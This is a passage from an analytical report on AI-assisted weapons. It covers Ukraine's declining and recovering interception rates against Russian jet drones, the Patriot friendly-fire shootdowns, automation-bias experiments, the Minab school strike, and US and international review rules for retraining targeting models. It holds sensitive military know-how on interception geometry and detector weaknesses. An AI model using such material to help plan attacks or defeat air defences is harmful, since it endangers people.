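| Summer | 50–60% | not published |
| Large attacks, average given on September 28 | 57% | 70% |
| September 30, daytime | 84% | 97% |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Night of December 6 | 80% | not published |

The 97% is calculated from the Air Force's totals for that day. Zelensky's 70% for ordinary drones is far below every other figure in its column, perhaps because it leaves out drones that Ukraine jammed rather than shot down. The last row's rate is based on 43 interceptions out of 54 jets. *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that this rate matches the figure of about 80% that commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi gave that day. It also warns that one attack cannot establish a long-term rate and that Zelensky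 and Drapatyi may have measured different periods in different ways.

Russia partly offset the recovery by launching more jets. About 300 a week evaded interception in October, and 255 still did in the late-November week, even though Ukraine's interception rate had risen by 11 points. People under attack therefore saw less improvement than they would expect from the rise in the interception rate.

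Ukraine took about five months to get from the first large jet attacks in July to a rate near 80%. The slow part was hardware, and new training data cannot make an interceptor fly faster. An unnamed Ukrainian official told The Wall Street Journal around the end of August that the country had a few hundred drones able to catch the newest models and needed thousands. A month later, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, still described mass production as the main challenge. Harasym and colleagues also blame Ukraine's leaders, who they say failed to anticipate the jets.

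### What stopped the jets

Interceptor drones account for only part of the recovery. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down around 40% of the jet-powered drones Russia launches, according to Defense Express' *Ukrainian F-16s Take Down 40% of russian Jet-Powered Shaheds*. If Ukraine stops 80% of them, F-16s account for half of the successes. Their pilots often fire short bursts from the aircraft's cannon, a technique they adapted for hunting drones. One unit's least experienced pilot has more than 60 kills. The pilots learned to deal with a new target during the same campaign, and nobody had to collect their flights and train a model on them.

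Missiles, mobile fire groups, French-built Mirage fighters, electronic warfare and interceptor drones account for the other half, but the military has not published each one's share. Within 13 days in November, Ukraine showed six ways to down jet drones, according to *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026). One was a laser that a presidential adviser considered not yet ready for mass production. Another was an armed ground robot, which brought down a jet drone on November 23 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine’s hunt for Russia’s jet Shaheds*). These two are too new to have had much effect on the national rate.

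Jamming may have helped too. By November 2, Ukraine had set up a large electronic-warfare system in Kyiv to disrupt the links of remotely controlled Shaheds, according to *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War says only that new jet-powered interceptors "may in part explain" the better October rate. Wild Hornets had just finished the first stage of combat tests on another new interceptor in early December, so the newest designs cannot have contributed much.

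### Why the rate fell

Speed is the simplest explanation for the fall. Marc Lange, an engineer who tests interceptors, compares an interceptor flying at 250 kilometers per hour with a Geran-4, one of the newer jet-powered drones, cruising at 400. The interceptor is 70 kilometers per hour faster than a propeller-driven drone flying at 180, but 150 kilometers per hour slower than the jet. In a chase from behind, it can't catch the jet, whether a pilot, a fixed guidance law or a neural network is steering.

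The interceptor could instead meet the jet head-on, but the two would then approach each other at 650 kilometers per hour, or about 180 meters per second. Lange doubts that anyone can steer a drone by hand into half a square meter at that speed. Software guidance would also be difficult, because at 30 frames a second the jet comes six meters closer between frames, and a detector that first recognizes it at 500 meters has less than three seconds to guide the interceptor. Altman reported in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (2026) that the Geran-4 also uses altitude to evade cheap interceptors.

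The shortage of suitable interceptors mattered almost as much. If Ukraine had 300 interceptors fast enough to catch jet drones in August, and every one had hit, they would have stopped 12% of the 2,500 jet drones. Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jet drones threaten the cheap layer of the defense rather than its missiles, which can still hit them. But Drapatyi acknowledged in December that missiles were in short supply for both ground launchers and fighters, and Zelensky said in November that maintenance was grounding F-16s.

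Restrictions on American satellite services are a weaker explanation, because Euronews reported them as recent in late October, two months after the rate had fallen. They may have slowed the recovery but probably didn't cause the decline. A lack of trained interceptor pilots is a plausible cause, especially with attacks at all hours, but there are no figures for how many pilots Ukraine had or needed.

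The propeller-driven drones can serve as a rough control group, because they faced the same tired crews and shortages but their speed did not triple. Ukraine's interception rate against them fell seven points, from about 96% in winter to 89% in October. Its rate against jets in October was another 23 points lower. This comparison suggests that most of the gap comes from the jets themselves and a smaller part from causes that affected both types, such as new routes, decoys and stretched crews. The split is approximate, since the winter figure may come from a different count and Russia may have sent the two types against different targets.

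### How much learned software could explain

If the comparison holds, the 23 points are the most that speed, altitude, scarce interceptors and failures of learned software could account for together. The public figures don't show how much each contributed. Learned software probably accounted for only a small share, because so few interceptors could reach the jets and most were probably flown by hand. SkyFall, for instance, added its AI module only to the newest version of the P1-SUN, and the module was presumably trained mostly on videos of propeller-driven drones.

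A detector trained on those videos might miss a jet because its shape is different. But the jets may be easier to find in infrared than the older drones. The drone veteran Serzh Marko argued in NV's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026) that the strong heat signature of their engines makes the jets good targets for infrared interceptors. A change in the enemy's equipment can therefore help one part of a learned system while defeating the interceptor that carries it.

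Manufacturers could measure the software's share by comparing interceptors of the same model, some guided by learned software and some flown by hand. Let $S$ be the success rate with software and $H$ the rate by hand, against propeller-driven drones and jets. The additional loss due to the software is

$$\Delta=(S_{\text{prop}}-S_{\text{jet}})-(H_{\text{prop}}-H_{\text{jet}}).$$

In a hypothetical case, the success rate falls from 70% to 30% with software and from 60% to 25% by hand. Only five points of the software's 40-point decline are specific to the software, and the other 35 would have occurred anyway. This five-point difference could instead be negative if software can steer accurately at 650 kilometers per hour and people cannot. Automated interceptors would then lose less against jets than manually steered ones, and learned software would be helping the success rate recover.

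The comparison is fair only if both groups fly against similar targets in similar weather. If commanders kept the automated interceptors for the hardest chases, the software would look worse than it is. It would help to log each chase's target type, software version, closing speed and moment of failure. If the software never marked a jet that was clearly in view, the detector failed. If it tracked the jet until the interceptor fell behind, the airframe was too slow. If it held the jet in view at a workable speed but missed when the jet turned, the guidance failed, which would most closely match the weakness that theory predicts for a cloned policy.

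## Whether human operators notice and correct the failures

Developers can study logs of failed engagements after an attack, but someone has to notice during the fighting that a weapon has become less reliable. To catch a change in the adversary's tactics, a supervising operator needs a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, time to judge it, information from outside the system, and feedback on past errors. In the best-documented failures, people either lacked these things or didn't use them.

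### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot sorted radar tracks by hand-programmed criteria, so the shootdowns are evidence about operators rather than about machine learning.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first of these incidents. A Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, flying straight at them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When it got no reply, the crew fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

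The symbol did not show the crew that the classification was doubtful. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The operators also had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about.

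Hawley (2007), an Army researcher, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests years earlier had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. This information never reached operator training, which had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

In the second shootdown, in April, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Adding more people does little to prevent such errors if they all rely on the same radar tracks and classification.

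The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. American Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about 0.005% of sorties but 18% of their 11 engagements. A system that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it recommends firing.

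The operators had been taught to trust the software, and it had performed well against the missiles it was meant to stop. Hawley therefore puts much of the blame on designers who automated functions without checking whether people could handle the remaining tasks, and on training that consisted of routine drills. A decade after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

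### Experiments with right and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting advice that deserves to be followed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

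After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten test rounds. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People were slightly more likely to change their answers in harder rounds, and less likely if they had done well in practice. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is sometimes right.

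Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets made these errors even though they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

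Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion by far the larger problem. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

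The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested as when told testing was still in progress. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the tests resemble the situation at hand. But a detector that passed extensive tests against last year's drones keeps its reputation after the enemy introduces a new drone, and well-trained operators may be the most inclined to rely on it.

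Neither experiment included an aid whose accuracy dropped partway through, and participants received no feedback after the practice rounds. The closest evidence comes from a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If this applies to weapons, months of good performance could leave operators poorly prepared for a sudden decline.

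The experiments also could not show whether people act when a system fails to alert them, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Malware detectors got worse over time mostly because they missed more threats. An operator cannot reject the classification of a drone that never appears on the screen, so having an operator approve each attack does not correct false negatives.

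### What officers report about trust

Surveys of officers show what makes them willing to trust AI, but not how they would behave in combat. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to estimate how much each one matters. Lushenko found that the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together.

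Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that service members generally doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary. According to the version published by the Modern War Institute, the experiment varied nine attributes of the technology, including how forces used it and who oversaw it. Trust depended on technical specifications, oversight and how effective people thought the machines were.

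A weapon's perceived effectiveness is a weak safeguard against tactical drift because it may still reflect how the weapon performed before the enemy changed tactics. Distrust may not be enough either. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve such weapons even when they don't trust them. An officer who suspects that a detector has become unreliable may still use it if the alternative is to let an attack through.

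### Old intelligence and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Investigators submitted findings to U.S. Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published the results of its inquiry by November 26.

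Press reports citing American officials blame the failure on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. U.S. forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. The reported failure involved stale data about a building, not a cloned policy or an enemy who had changed tactics. It is relevant here because people had several chances to discover that the data was out of date.

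The United States had classified the site as military years earlier. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes commercial satellite images from 2018 that already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database, so the information did not reach the people who needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as central failures.

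Intelligence officers are expected to check older target data against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The software for developing targets also included alerts, but three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

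Yet some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If both accounts are correct, people overrode warnings at one stage while colleagues assumed that software would catch the problem at another. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The speed of the strikes may have discouraged checking. U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Each decision could take longer than that, because many people can review targets at once and can start before a war. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review also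 listed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

A learned detector could warn its operator about unfamiliar inputs, much as the malware system set aside unusual apps. Minab is a reason not to expect too much from such warnings, because people there reportedly bypassed the alerts even though the school could not move and its appearance had changed years before. An operator facing a fast drone may have only six seconds, which is too little time to investigate a warning even if they take it seriously.

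### Approving attacks and monitoring results

An operator who approves an attack decides whether one target is legitimate and whether to strike it, and can stop a particular mistake before it kills anyone. Someone who monitors performance looks across many attacks for a change in the rate of misses or mistaken targets, and can find a pattern too weak to see in any single attack. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot and later advised the U.S. government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a person or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards."

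A small calculation shows why an individual operator may not notice a serious decline. Suppose an interceptor's software succeeds in 95% of engagements until the enemy changes tactics, after which it succeeds in 80%. An operator then supervises ten engagements. The chance of seeing no more than one miss is

$$0.8^{10}+10\times0.2\times0.8^{9}\approx 0.38.$$

If the software's miss rate rose from 5% to 20%, more than a third of operators would still see one miss or none. That is an ordinary result for software that works 95% of the time, so these operators would have no reason to suspect a change.

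A more formal rule would raise an alarm after a certain number of misses. Let $X$ be the number of misses in 27 engagements, and raise the alarm if there are at least four. Then

$$P(X\ge4\mid 5\%\text{ misses})\approx 4\%,\qquad P(X\ge4\mid 20\%\text{ misses})\approx 82\%.$$

A rule that counts misses over a fixed number of engagements needs at least 27 engagements to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% and detect the decline at least 80% of the time. How long it takes to collect them depends on who is counting. The weekly numbers in this table are invented.

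| Who pools the results | Engagements per week | Time to reach 27 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 2 | more than 13 weeks |
| A unit of ten operators | 20 | 9–10 days |
| A force of 100 operators | 200 | about one day |

If the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, the single operator will not collect enough evidence about one change before the next, but a busy unit might. The Ukrainian unit whose interceptors encountered Shaheds that dodged had downed 60 to 70 Shaheds in six weeks, so it would have reached 27 engagements in less than three weeks. All the American Patriot units in Iraq combined had only 11 engagements.

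The table's estimates are optimistic because they assume the count starts on the day the enemy changes tactics and someone records every result correctly. If 100 units each applied the rule once while their software was working normally, about four would raise a false alarm. Investigators would then have to distinguish real drift from the effects of bad weather or chance.

Pooling results can also hide a local problem. If one unit in 20 meets a new tactic and its success rate drops to 80%, the average for the whole force falls only from 95% to 94.25%, assuming equal numbers of engagements. The force needs to compare results across units and target types as well as watch the overall rate.

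Sorting by target type can speed up detection. Suppose the overall rate fell to 80% because a quarter of the intruders were a new type that the software stopped only 35% of the time. An alarm triggered by two misses in the first four encounters with the new type would detect the problem 87% of the time, and would go off by chance only 1.4% of the time if the software still worked. Four such encounters would take about 16 engagements in total, compared with 27 without sorting, but only if someone recognized that the intruders were different and recorded it.

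Attacks on friendly or civilian targets should be counted separately, because a high success rate against enemies can hide them. The first such attack should trigger an investigation. Waiting for a statistically clear rise in such deaths would be indefensible, because even one more mistake can kill, as when a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after the loss of the Tornado.

People outside the military can do some of this monitoring too. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia during early experiments with military AI and found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. The title refers to an increase, but a comparison over time does not show that AI caused it, since the targets or the pace of strikes may also have changed. Operators could not have seen such a trend by approving one strike at a time.

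### When people adapt faster than software

A common reply to worries about learned weapons is that people can cope with surprises even if a fixed model can't. The war in Ukraine provides some support for this. Soldiers noticed when Shaheds began to dodge, and F-16 pilots learned to shoot down jet-powered drones with cannon fire.

The pilots had advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. They chased the same kinds of targets repeatedly, saw for themselves what the targets did, usually learned quickly whether an attack had worked, and could try something else next time. The Patriot crews had a symbol on a screen, about a minute to respond, and training that rewarded fast reactions. People probably adapt quickly in conditions like the pilots' but hardly at all in those the Patriot crews faced.

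Even with more control, people can make things worse. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Human operators are also a useful check only when their errors differ from the system's, and in the outdoor interceptor test the operators and the detector mistook the same object for the target.

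Training can make operators more likely to notice and correct failures. Hawley cites the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot crews practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises." Crews who practice only routine drills may think they are ready for combat because they are good at the drills. To prepare crews for adversaries who change tactics, instructors could make a simulated detector less accurate without warning and record how many engagements pass before the crew notices.

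Noticing a failure also helps only if the operator has a better option. A strike drone's pilot can sometimes take over when the software has a bad target lock. But against a jet-powered drone, an operator may steer no better than the faulty software, and holding fire may let the drone through. The most useful decision then comes between attacks, when a commander with results from many units can withdraw the software, restrict it to targets it still handles well, or use a different weapon against the new drones. The commander needs the authority to do this before the developers finish an update, and operators need a quick way to report suspected failures, even before they can prove them.

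## What legal and policy texts require when enemy or software changes

Most rules for autonomous weapons cover changes to the weapon rather than changes in the enemy's tactics. When a new tactic makes a targeting model unreliable, a military can often keep using the model under its old approval. A version retrained to fix the problem may need new tests, a new legal review and, for some weapons, the approval of three senior officials.

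### Testing under the American directive

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures, and it required measures that would "ensure" the weapon worked.

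Scharre (2023), director of studies at CNAS, calls the newer wording "a softer requirement." The newer wording is also more achievable, because no test can guarantee performance against a tactic that nobody has thought of. The added words about countermeasures require testers to simulate an enemy who fights back, but the testers still decide which countermeasures are realistic.

The directive requires testing to continue after the initial operational tests. Developers must check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features," and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." This implies a retraining cycle, but the directive doesn't set a maximum length for one.

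These duties protect better against engaging the wrong target than against missing the right one, which the directive addresses much less explicitly. The service must order more tests when it needs them to be confident that the weapon will avoid "unintended engagements" and resist interference. An interceptor that overlooks a new type of drone doesn't engage anything, so a rising miss rate does not clearly trigger the duty. The directive counts such misses as failures, but it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. A commander still has obvious reasons to investigate misses.

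### When a change needs new approval

Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

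Although this list includes countermeasures, it applies only to modified versions of a weapon. Read literally, the directive requires no new senior review if the enemy changes tactics and the military leaves the software alone, so the weapon keeps its approval even though it performs worse. Retraining the model to fix the problem may require new approval, because it creates a modified version with a different algorithm and different expected countermeasures.

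Other parts of the directive reduce this imbalance. The duty to monitor applies even if the software stays the same, and commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. A commander could conclude that an approval based on tests against slow drones doesn't cover jets. But someone has to notice the difference and act on it, whereas a developer who wants to install an update has to ask whether the approval covers it.

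The directive doesn't define what counts as a substantial difference for a neural network. Counting changed weights would not help, since retraining can alter most of them slightly. Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behavior significantly, in ways that are hard to trace.

Many weapons never need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to attack by themselves. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. An interceptor protecting an American base from a wave of Shaheds could choose its own targets without a senior review, but a strike drone that searches for tanks by itself would need one. As of 2019, no weapon was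 known to have gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing rules. Exempt weapons also need testing and legal review. According to Just Security, some weapons capable of attacking autonomously are semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator's decision. A change in how forces intend to use such a weapon could bring it under the senior review, even without retraining.

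### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. No published update could be found as of early December. The memorandum also requires a review every year, and CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires rigorous testing. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." That standard is demanding for learned software, which tends to fail in those conditions. The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could still supply frequent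 updates, but it would need approval before installing any that materially change the system.

On June 12, a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid revision if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or restricted operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Congress was also working on legislation, and a Senate committee approved one set of rules (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

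The Pentagon has meanwhile tried to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, which face some of the fastest changes. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued corrected guidance in November to reform the department's historically lengthy process for buying and fielding these weapons. Faster purchases would get a new interceptor to troops sooner, but its software would still need updates after it arrived.

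### Article 36 and the legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, and lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as binding on states outside the protocol. But Wood and Hamilton note that the Pentagon has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

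American military lawyers examine whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Retraining a detector can affect only the second of these, by changing whether forces can direct the weapon at military targets and away from civilian ones. It doesn't change the injuries the warhead causes or move the weapon into a banned category. A lawyer assessing an update therefore mostly needs to know which objects the new model mistakes for targets, and test results are the best evidence of that.

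American rules on modified weapons differ. A Pentagon directive on the law of war requires legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under Army policy, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The directive might therefore require a review of every retrained model, while the Army policy might not require one for a model trained to find the same targets under new camouflage.

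Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, so a change in enemy tactics wouldn't normally trigger a review of an existing one. The law on individual attacks partly fills this gap. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that they are not. A commander who learns that a detector now confuses buses with missile launchers can't rely on an old legal opinion to keep using it in the same way.

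### British, NATO and Ukrainian rules

Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. *JSP 936* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, covers AI systems throughout their lives and makes named senior officers responsible for them. That should make it clearer who has to act when a model deteriorates than under the American directive, which leaves this to several offices working together.

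NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The ethical principles in the American directive are nearly identical. Neither set specifies an error rate or a deadline that would require a military to retest.

Ukraine has the most experience with rapid updates, but CSIS reports that it has no formal definition of autonomous weapons. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine must still review every new weapon under Article 36, whether or not it calls the weapon autonomous. I found no public Ukrainian rule on when a retrained model needs another review.

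### Tires on tanks

At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and technical experts discussed a case in which an enemy put tires on tanks. The tires caused autonomous weapons' sensors to stop recognizing the tanks as military targets, so forces wanted to update the software. Two U.S. Army officers argue in a Lieber Institute essay that such updates sometimes have to arrive within hours rather than weeks or months.

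Suppose the weapon is a strike drone that searches an area for tanks. Soldiers send back images of tire-covered tanks, developers label them and retrain the detector, and the new version finds nearly all the tanks in a separate set of recent images. The detector may have learned to recognize a tank under tires, or it may have learned that a heap of tires means a tank. Either would produce the same score if every heap in the images had a tank under it. The cloned drone pilot that repeated its last command did well on recordings for a similar reason.

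To tell the two apart, testers need images of tire dumps, roadblocks, trucks carrying tires, and farms where tires hold down plastic sheeting. They also need images of tanks without tires, in case the update has made the detector worse at finding those. Even a low error rate can be dangerous. If an area contains 20 civilian heaps or loads of tires for every tire-covered tank, a detector that mistakes 5% of those heaps and loads for tanks will mark about one civilian object for each real target.

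The intended use hasn't changed, because the drone still attacks tanks. Its anticipated effects may have changed, depending on how it responds to the civilian heaps. The unit therefore can't tell whether the Army's rule requires a new legal opinion until it has done much of the testing the opinion would rely on. The essay urges the Army to decide at what point retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

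This drone is not exempt from the senior review. If officials approved it for tanks with improvised coverings of any kind, they could treat tires as part of the earlier approval. If the approval and its tests covered only paint and nets, a new review would be easier to justify. A broad approval saves time later, but officials would have good reason to grant one only after tests against many kinds of covering.

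While the tests continue, the unit could let the new software suggest targets and require an operator to approve each one. This would catch some errors and show how the software behaves in the field. Operator approval wouldn't work where jamming cuts the video link, and an operator looking at a small, blurry image may mistake a heap of tires for a tank.

### The cost of delay and the cost of haste

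Slow review leaves troops with a weapon that the enemy has learned to beat. According to Wood and Hamilton, testing can take longer than developing the next version. By the time reviewers find a defect, developers may have built several versions on top of the faulty one and have to rework them all.

Hurried fixes can cause new failures. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the U.S. Army tried to give people more control by having crews keep launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step. Before the second shootdown, a tactical director ordered launchers to be ready as a precaution, and the system fired automatically. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites an account by Hawley in which the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

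A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff between updating software quickly and testing it longer. A force faces 50 attack drones a week. Its current software stops 40% of them and an update would stop 80%, so each week of delay lets 20 more drones through. But one update in 20 has a defect that could make the software attack friendly aircraft. A two-day test finds 80% of these defects, and a three-week review finds 95%.

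| | Two-day test | Three-week review |
|---|---|---|
| Extra drones that get through during the delay | about 6 | 60 |
| Updates released with a serious defect | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |

With the longer review, about 54 more drones get through per update, and one more defective update is stopped in every 133. That means about 7,200 more drones get through for each defective release prevented. In this example, the short test is probably the better choice, especially if the force can quickly withdraw an update that goes wrong.

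The answer depends on the weapon. If guns or missiles can stop most of the extra drones, waiting does much less harm. A strike drone that misses tanks for three weeks may do its own side little harm if artillery can hit the same tanks, while a defective update could kill civilians. The calculation can't justify using an unlawful weapon, however much harm the delay does. But it suggests that reviewers should put the most effort into finding defects that short tests miss, and should set different timetables for an interceptor over a base and a strike drone over a town.

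### Limits agreed in advance

The best way to reduce delay may be to do most of the review before the enemy changes tactics. The Lieber Institute essay suggests one legal review for a base system, with lawyers in the theater of war reviewing later modifications. It also proposes letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews and setting up a central board to fast-track urgent cases. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues in the Australian Army's journal, describes a similar approach in which authorities approve in advance the permitted types of model, limits on their inputs, and ranges for mission settings.

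Electronic warfare has a good precedent. An Australian unit regularly produces new data files so that aircraft can recognize new threats, and it doesn't need to treat each file as a new aircraft. A neural network is harder to update safely because new examples of one target can change how it responds to others. Limits on the type of model or its inputs can't prevent this, so advance approval should also set limits on measured behavior.

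For example, the approval could require every update to pass a test on civilian and friendly objects. Suppose the update makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases. To be 95% confident that its true error rate is below $r$, testers need

$$(1-r)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 test cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A computer can check 3,000 stored images in minutes, so running the test could fit into a very short update cycle. Collecting the images takes longer, because thirty frames from one video of a truck are hardly better than one. The result also applies only to objects like those in the test set. If the set has no trucks carrying tires, passing the test is weak evidence that the update can handle them.

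Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies even earlier, during development. Companies could use the advice as they saw fit, which would make them more willing to accept the advisers but would also let them avoid awkward questions. The advisers could help developers prepare good evidence, but someone independent of the company would still have to judge it.

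### Adaptation in the field

West and colleagues want armies to be able to modify autonomous systems between engagements. Their proposed process would create, check and distribute an update within 24 to 72 hours. A deployable unit of AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists would test updates in a simulated copy of the system before installing them.

The case for this is that soldiers meet a new tactic first and have the most recent recordings of it. In mid-2022, Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. West and colleagues report that soldiers sent images to volunteer technicians, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. At that speed, an update can arrive while the enemy is still using the tactic.

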